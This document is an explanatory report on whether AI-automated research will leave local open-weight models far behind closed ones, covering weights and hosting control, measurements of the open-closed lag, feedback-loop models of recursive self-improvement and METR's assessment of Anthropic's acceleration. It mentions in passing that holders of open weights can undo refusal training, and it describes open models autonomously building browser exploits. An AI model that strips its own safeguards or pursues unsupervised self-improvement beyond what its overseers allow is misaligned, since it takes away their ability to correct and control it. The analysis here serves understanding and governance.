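# Whether self-improving AI would make local open-weight models obsolete, and what would follow for governance

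## Open weights, hosted models and self-improving AI

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep the weights closed, and either sell use of the models over the internet or reserve them for their own staff. Both kinds of model can write software, draft documents and operate other computer programs, and open-weight models have so far stayed close enough behind closed ones to give many users a real choice. It is uncertain whether that choice will last, because the leading developers now use their best closed models for a growing part of their own research and engineering.

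### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of small, connected processing units loosely inspired by neurons. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers show the network examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. In a model that handles images, the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces, though nobody specified either.

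The largest models have trillions of parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. In practice, a model's weights are very large files, and anyone who has them can copy them like other files.

Training produces the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers usually train a model to decline harmful requests at this stage. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

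Inference is the process of running a trained model each time somebody uses it. When a person asks for help planning a trip, for example, the computer runs the request through the finished weights and produces an itinerary, without changing the weights. Newer "reasoning" models need more computation per request because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, but a single request still uses a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training. Much of the appeal of open weights comes from this difference, because the developer pays for training once and everyone who downloads the model pays only for inference.

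A model is also only one part of the product that most people know. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Somebody who downloads weights gets only the model, without any filters that the developer runs around its hosted version.

### Open-weight and open-source models

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more in its Open Source AI Definition. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent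 system. Developers may keep data private if they cannot share it, but they must still describe it.

Most open-weight releases meet the first of these demands and little else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. Some fall short even on the freedom to use the model, because their licences restrict it; Meta's Llama models are the usual example. Other models are fully open, such as the national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* treats openness as a spectrum from wholly private to fully open, along which a developer can open or restrict the code, the data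 and the weights separately.

A user who has only a model's weights can run the model, test it and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. But the Open Source Initiative points out that the user cannot replicate the model's development or find out where in the process a bias or fault arose.

Users can adapt a published model, but a better successor has to come from somebody who has the data, the code and the chips. So although no developer can take back the weights it has already published, people who rely on open-weight models still depend on some developer choosing to publish new ones.

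### Who controls a running model

"Running AI locally" can mean running a small model on a phone or a very large one in a company's data centre. People sometimes also use the phrase for open-weight models that run on someone else's computers. The differences matter because each arrangement lets different people inspect or change the model and monitor or stop its use.

| Arrangement | Who can inspect the weights | Who can alter the model | Who can monitor its use | Who can switch it off |
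|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model on a personal device | Anyone | The device's owner | The device's owner | The device's owner |
| Large open-weight model on an organisation's own or rented servers | Anyone | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation; on rented servers, also the company that owns them |
| Closed model reached through its provider | The provider | The provider, which may let customers fine-tune it | The provider | The provider |

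As an example of AI on a personal device, Mozilla describes cassava farmers in East Africa who diagnose sick plants with a model that runs on their phones, even without a network. No request leaves the phone, so no company can log it or refuse it. If the model's developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make the farmers install it. Such models have to be small, though, and the strongest open-weight models are far too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. A local model can also be closed. A phone maker can build one into its software and replace it with the next update, which gives the owner the privacy of local use but little of the control.

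An organisation with its own servers can run a much stronger model. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it said customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or customise them with their own data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the security risks of AI models and does not support open weights uncritically, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists similar advantages: no data goes back to the model's developer, and the developer cannot change or retire a model that people are using. The organisation gains this control, but its employees do not. A bank that runs its own model can log every request its employees make, just as an outside provider could.

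If a customer runs an open-weight model on rented servers, the cloud company can end the contract, and the model then stops. But the customer can copy the same files to another company's machines and carry on, so they depend on the cloud company much less than they would on the provider of a closed model.

An open-weight model can also be hosted. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its website and API on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July (Willison, 2026). Until the weights came out, Kimi K3's users were in the same position as users of any closed model. Many people use hosted open-weight models even when they could download them. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes keeping Anthropic's coding tool but using a routing service, OpenRouter, to send its requests to Kimi K3 instead of Anthropic's model. Whoever hosts the model can record or block those requests,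 but customers can switch if another company hosts the same weights. AISI also avoided the developers' own services when it tested two Chinese open-weight models.

A closed model runs on computers that the provider controls, and the user only sends requests and receives answers. The provider can keep records, screen requests with automatic filters, suspend an account, repair a fault for all customers at once or withdraw the model. Customers can modify the model only if the provider allows it. Some providers let them fine-tune it through the programming interface, which changes its behaviour without revealing the weights.

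Monitoring, filters and user bans all depend on control over access, as AISI stresses, so a developer that publishes a model's weights loses these safeguards for every copy outside its own service. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but someone who holds the weights can often undo that training. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people find open-weight models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this would deter many casual misusers, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. For a security agency, the main defect of open weights is that nobody can recall those copies, but this permanence is also a good reason for a hospital to build its record-keeping around an open-weight model.

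### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". The student can pick up some abilities far more cheaply this way than by training from scratch. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. The method needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, so it can work on closed models too. Because it depends on a stronger model, distillation alone helps a follower catch up but does not move the leaders forward.

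Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published a chart of how much code its staff produce, which separately marks when employees got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when the model was released. Between internal access and release, a company's strongest model does not appear in any public comparison, and outsiders generally know little about what it can do or what the company uses it for.

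Research automation means AI systems do the work of AI research and engineering. Engineering includes writing code and keeping training runs going, while research includes deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot, to using agents that edited whole files, to using agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's software. People still chose most of the goals, and Anthropic said Claude remained clearly worse at this than they were.

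Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. It resembles a machinist using a lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe, then using that one to make a better one still. In AI, a model might rewrite a company's training software so that it runs faster. Researchers could then try more ideas on the same chips, and the model that came out of those trials would be better at rewriting training software. In mid-2026, people still decided what to make next in automated AI research, as the machinist does. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for the case where a system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. The definition does not specify a speed, so a loop that brought smaller gains with each turn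 would still qualify, and it might give its owner only a modest lead.

### The main developers in December 2026

On the benchmark index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the strongest closed model on public sale at the start of December was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other leading closed models come from OpenAI (the GPT-6 family) and Google (Gemini). In China, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish the weights of strong models. Elsewhere, the main open-weight developers include Amazon, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and the French company Mistral. Amazon's Ergo leads the American open-weight models on the same index. Some companies release both kinds of model. OpenAI, for example, released two open-weight models in August 2025 but keeps its best ones closed.

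### The question

If AI systems take over AI research, will the companies that own the best ones get so far ahead that serious work requires a model only a few companies have, whether they host it for others or keep it for themselves? If that happens or looks likely, who should have access to those systems, and what rules should bind the companies that hold them?

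## What it would mean for local models to become obsolete

The prediction that local models will become obsolete may mean that nobody will have a use for them, or only that people who rely on them will lose business to competitors with better models. In security, it may mean that defenders with local models could not stop, or even check on, whoever holds stronger systems. Some forecasts leave out open-weight models altogether, which implies that governments could safely ignore them. Each of these predictions needs different evidence, and any one can come true without the others.

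### Four meanings of "obsolete"

Suppose a clinic uses a local model to summarize patients' records so that the records stay private on its own servers. The task does not get harder when someone releases a better model, so a local model that wrote good summaries last year will write equally good ones next year. The model becomes useless only if it falls below the standard the work requires, and better models elsewhere do not cause that by themselves.

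Some of the clinic's work is harder than it looks, though. Patients with chronic illnesses can have enormous files, and Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A summary that omits an allergy could harm the patient. If hosted models learn to catch dangerous drug combinations that doctors miss, patients and insurers may also come to expect that of every clinic, and a plain summary would no longer be enough. Still, when Mozilla asked some 1,400 developers what made open models hard to use, more named the cost of infrastructure and computing (27%) than performance (17%).

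A software firm has a higher standard to meet, because customers compare its products with those of its rivals. METR, a research organisation, rates models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time. In September 2026, Mozilla used METR's data to put the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, and estimated that open-weight models reach a given level about 4.4 months after closed ones. It concluded that either kind of model would do for jobs under eight hours, and neither would for jobs over twelve. A firm using open-weight models is therefore at a disadvantage mainly on jobs of eight to twelve hours, and that range moves upward as both kinds of model improve.

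On professional work graded by experts, the closed Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63 of every 100 comparisons. Whether a firm would accept the weaker model depends partly on price. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, on tasks that both models solved every time, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Many firms will not have to choose between open and closed models, since half of the developers in Mozilla's survey use both.

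Benchmarks can also hide a competitive disadvantage. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests chosen by their research firm, SemiAnalysis. They and their coworkers still prefer Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to the tools Anthropic has built around its model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

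A state that defends its networks has more to fear from a better model, because an attacker can use it against the state. Suppose its security staff use a local model to search government software for flaws, since they won't send details of their networks to a foreign company. If an attacker has a stronger model that finds flaws theirs misses, the local model is outmatched, however much it has improved since last year. The defenders can read their own source code and can often fix a flaw without working out how to exploit it, so they may manage with a somewhat weaker model than the attacker's. It is unclear how much weaker, and tests on AISI's simulated networks can't settle this because those networks contain no active defenders.

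For a state with access to the best closed models, the lag of open-weight models behind them is useful. AISI describes it as "preparation time", in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before the same hacking abilities appear in models without safeguards. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to get ready. In a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies had given up on keeping powerful hacking abilities from malicious actors.

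An auditor who uses a local model to check a stronger model's work may also be outmatched, depending on the kind of work. A simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof that it could never have found. But a local model may well overlook a subtle weakness that a stronger closed model has left in a large piece of software.

Governments could ignore open-weight models only if nothing people did with them mattered much, and a model that is well behind the best can still do harm. On hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Yet in a controlled test it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *GLM-5.3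 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with the same ability, and restricted access to it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox test is consistent with their finding. A security agency had more reason to worry about GLM-5.3 than about any earlier model that people could download, even though a firm that could afford the best closed model might have dismissed it as second-rate.

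Local models can be uncompetitive while their absolute ability, and the harm they can do, still rises. If open-weight models stay six months behind, they gain each dangerous ability six months late. A large lead might reduce the danger if the owners of stronger systems used it to fix the world's software first. But the Firefox test shows how hard that is, because fixes already existed and the attacks worked on browsers that had not received them.

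The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* criticises several well-known forecasts for leaving out open-source AI. In those scenarios, nearly all of AI's large effects come from closed models that one or two companies and governments control. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, expects that regulators will need separate safety rules for open-weight models, because users can modify them and developers can't recall them. He is arguing for American investment in such models, but both reasons would still apply however far the models lagged behind closed ones.

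### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI systems which automate research will make local models obsolete has five premises:

1. Research automation speeds up the leading developers more than it speeds up their followers.
2. The leaders' advances do not reach followers soon enough to cancel this advantage.
3. Strong models cannot run at a useful scale on hardware that their users control.
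4. Developers do not publish the weights of the strongest models.
5. Being behind matters for the purpose at hand.

If all five premises hold, anyone with that purpose needs a system that a few companies control. The conclusion can also follow from fewer premises. If strong models need hardware that hardly anyone owns, local users can't run them even when a developer publishes its best weights. And users who can run any model still fall behind if the leaders publish nothing and followers can't keep up. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to show either that being behind doesn't matter for the purpose, or that somebody will publish a strong enough model that users can run.

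The premise about research automation depends partly on what leading companies let others do with their models. Willison points to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5, which says the company limited the model's effectiveness for requests aimed at frontier AI development. He also quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who objected that a company which wants to slow such work should keep its own staff from using the model for it too. If a leader's employees have the full model and everyone else has a restricted one, automation will speed up the leader more.

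This doesn't mean the lead will last. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, expects developers to use their best models internally and release much less capable ones, which would support the premise about publication. But he thinks it is far from obvious that self-improvement would lock in a lead, as some people in the industry hope. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance, others work out how and copy it, and the gap closes until the next advance. The argument succeeds only if automation would break that cycle or make each advance so large that followers remain far behind even as they copy.

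The general claim that local models "will be obsolete" is too broad, because being behind matters more to some users than to others. It hardly matters for the clinic with short, simple records. It matters for the software firm if customers notice the difference and will pay for it. The state with no access to closed models has the most to lose, because its opponents choose which weaknesses to attack.

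### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first matched it. Raschka did this with an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

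Such figures depend on the day they are measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model came out. Measuring only on release days therefore understates the average lag.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag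 was four months, and the average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This rule favors open models, and the lag would have been six months if the researchers had required a strictly higher score.

Other measurements cover narrower abilities. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated multi-step attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and on the 32-step attack it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the seven-month figure less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which compared models by the length of hacking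 task they could complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to software engineering.

| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
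| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general index | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day, ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
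| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after the closed model it matched on AISI's short tasks, but CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI's set included two benchmarks whose questions developers could not have seen in advance, whereas a developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones when the test is private.

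An analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 compared how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. It defined the lag as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. The lag was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Some of that difference may be an artefact. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and a poor installation can lower a model's scores. Some of the "private" tests had also partly leaked to closed developers, which would exaggerate the lag. But a clinic's records and a firm's code are like private tests in that nobody has trained a model to do well on them, so six months or more is a safer assumption for planning than Raschka's three.

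Whether the lag is shrinking is less clear. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten it measured through most of 2025, but AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, both slightly less than in early 2026. The forum analysis found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

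Cloutier and colleagues reach a more optimistic result for open models. They divide recent history into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and find that the time open-weight models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But leading companies released models every 51 days on average in that era, down from 120 days in the era before, so the gap has not narrowed when measured in releases.

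Extending a straight line through such data can mislead. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin himself doubted this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measure of the lag was 93 days.

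All these figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models. Developers have their models before anyone else does, so the lag behind internal models is longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. If a closed model were released 114 days after its training ended and an open-weight model matched it 93 days later, the open-weight model would be 207 days, or nearly seven months, behind the internal one. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, but people who need local models can't download them.

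### Rate, lag and gap

Lag is a length of time, while the capability gap is a difference in ability on a single date. If an open-weight model matches what the leader could do some months ago, the gap between them is whatever the leader has gained since:

gap = rate × lag

The rate here is the leader's average improvement per month over the period of the lag. Epoch AI's figures of an 8-point gap and a four-month lag imply a rate of 2 points a month. That round number is only illustrative, since Epoch AI's stricter lag of six months would imply about 1.3.

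Now suppose that research automation doubles the rate to 4 points a month. If open-weight developers still take four months to catch up, the gap grows to 16 points. On Epoch AI's index, that is about the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. To keep the gap at 8 points, open-weight developers would have to catch up in two months.

Both quantities can change. In Mozilla's fit to METR's data, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the lag, measured by looking back as Raschka does, would shrink by about five months a year, and open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and trends over such a short period can easily change.

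The gap matters more to the software firm, because customers compare the products available at the same time. A state with access to closed models should care more about the lag, which determines how long defenders have to prepare. If the rate of improvement doubled and the gap stayed at 8 points, the firm would be no worse off on this measure, but the state would have two months to repair its systems instead of four.

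## Whether automated research widens the leaders' advantage

Developers of open-weight models can also use AI in their research. If automation sped up every developer equally and at once, the capability gap would stay the same. The gap widens only if automation helps the leaders more, or helps them earlier in a process where each improvement makes the next one come sooner. There is good evidence that at least one leader has sped up, but it is much harder to tell whether the speed-up is compounding and whether followers are missing out on it.

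### How the loop works

AI improves when developers use more computing power or better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts almost everything except hardware as software, including training algorithms, the design of the network, the choice of data and the tools around the finished model. More computing power requires new chips, but a developer can use better software on the chips it already has. That makes software the faster route for a self-improving system, which would go round in four steps:

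1. AI agents look for improvements to the training software. They write code, run experiments and interpret the results.
2. Some of the improvements work. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve, for example, found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.
3. The developer trains its next model with the improved software and gets a stronger model from the same chips.
4. The stronger model does better research. If the new software also makes models cheaper to run, the same chips can run more copies, and the company has more researchers as well as better ones.

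People in the industry often describe the gain from a software improvement as a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, a developer gets the result that would have taken twice the compute under the old software. When improvements don't interfere with each other, their multipliers can be multiplied, so gains of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 combine to about 2.3.

Forethought cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, a developer four months behind the leader needs about 1.4 times as much compute to match the leader's model. If the halving time dropped to four months and the follower stayed four months behind, it would need twice as much.

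Speeding up one part of research does much less than speeding up all of it. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and an AI agent makes that part ten times faster. The same work now takes 64% of the week, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as productive. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the researcher would be only about 1.7 times as productive, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

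This is why some of the most striking numbers from inside the companies are weak evidence of the overall pace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes an internal test in which each new Claude model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview increased it about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic also found that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2025, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

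For research to go much faster, AI has to take over work that people still do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two kinds of progress. More efficient software gets more research labour out of each chip, while more capable software shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

### When progress speeds up

Economists have a standard way to model research, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI:

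rate of software improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the current level of software and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further 1% gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. The exponent λ is at most 1 because twice as many researchers may get less than twice as much done, for instance if they duplicate each other's work.

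The two exponents combine into one number, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is how many times software doubles when research effort doubles. As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software supplies more research effort, and the pace of further progress depends on r.

If r is 1.5, one doubling of research effort brings 1.5 doublings of software. Those supply 1.5 doublings of AI research effort, which bring 2.25 doublings of software, and each later round is larger than the one before. If r is 0.7, the rounds shrink to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a steady percentage rate.

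So a feedback loop can exist without running away, but past data put r somewhat above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Forethought reached a similar conclusion by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew.

These estimates are shaky, though. Headcount is a crude measure of research effort, and nearly all the data come from a time when people did the research. The existing data can't reliably distinguish an r of 1.2 from an r of 0.9, even though the two lead to very different futures. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and argues for running targeted experiments rather than fitting more models to the same weak data.

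### What a four-month lead is worth

If r stays above 1, the model produces a curve that gets steeper until it reaches infinity on a particular date. No real system could do that, but the curve may still describe the period before something stops it. The simplest version is:

ability = 1/(T − t)

T is the date on which the formula would give infinity, and t is today's date, both in months. The full model gives similar curves with other powers of (T − t), depending on φ and λ. A follower that moves along the same curve four months later has an ability of 1/(T − t + 4).

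| Months until T | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

In this example, the follower automates its research just as well as the leader, but four months later. It never falls more than four months behind, yet it goes from three quarters of the leader's ability to a fifth.

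Fast progress alone would not widen the leaders' advantage. If ability doubled every four months, a leader would always have twice the ability of a follower who stayed four months behind. The ratio would grow only if the doublings came faster over time. "Ability" is also an abstract quantity here, and a model with five times as much would not necessarily write a clinic's summaries any better.

The leader's advantage shrinks if progress meets a ceiling. There must be some limit to how much better software can make a fixed set of chips, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also from Forethought, treats the distance to that limit as one of the main unknowns. Suppose the highest possible ability is 100, and each developer closes half of its remaining distance every four months. If the leader starts at 90 and the follower at 80, a year later they are at 98.75 and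 97.5. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 1.25, without the follower learning the leader's secrets or working any faster.

The gap between the leader and its rivals could widen for a year or two and then close. The leader might still keep an advantage, depending on what it did in the meantime. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A company could use a brief lead to win customers or buy chips, which it would keep after its rivals' software had caught up.

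The ceiling also depends on hardware. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips may match its software and still be unable to train as large a model or run as many copies of it. In that case, the leader would remain able to do more even after the software gap closed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up a leading developer. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models,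 mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models the company had not released. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

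The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR added models from all developers. METR suggested that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9.

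METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which leaves better methods, better data or both. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain and that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding anything "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that what it has learned would help its rivals, which is a reason to ask how long such things stay secret.

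Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In a confidential version that METR was allowed to read, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

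*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that a pseudonymous blogger has kept since 2024, suggests a different explanation. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, a year after OpenAI did. On the public capabilities index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not roughly double until late 2025. If AI agents had caused the second doubling, we might expect the field as a whole to be moving four times as fast as it originally did, but it isn't, and each company has had only one doubling.

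Other evidence fits this account for the earlier part of the period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have been unusually large for its time. If so, part of its jump came from compute and might not recur.

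METR's guess concerns the acceleration in autumn 2026, and it had already allowed for other causes in 2025, so the two accounts overlap less than they seem to. If Anthropic gained from a training method that OpenAI already had, others, including open-weight developers, can adopt it and get the same boost. But if AI agents produced most of the gain, Anthropic's next model should speed the company up again.

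### Longer tasks and lower loss

METR also applies its 50% task-length measure, or "time horizon", to work relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months and reached up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The researchers had to add harder tasks because the best models were nearing the limit of what the old ones could measure.

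Most of those tasks have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because the developer can reward right answers automatically and repeat the exercise millions of times. But a decision about which line of research to pursue may take months to evaluate, and people can still disagree about whether it was right.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse when METR tried tasks that depend more on judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If progress on these abilities stays slow, the researcher in the earlier example still has to do the other 60% of the week's work, and speeding up coding further adds little to the loop.

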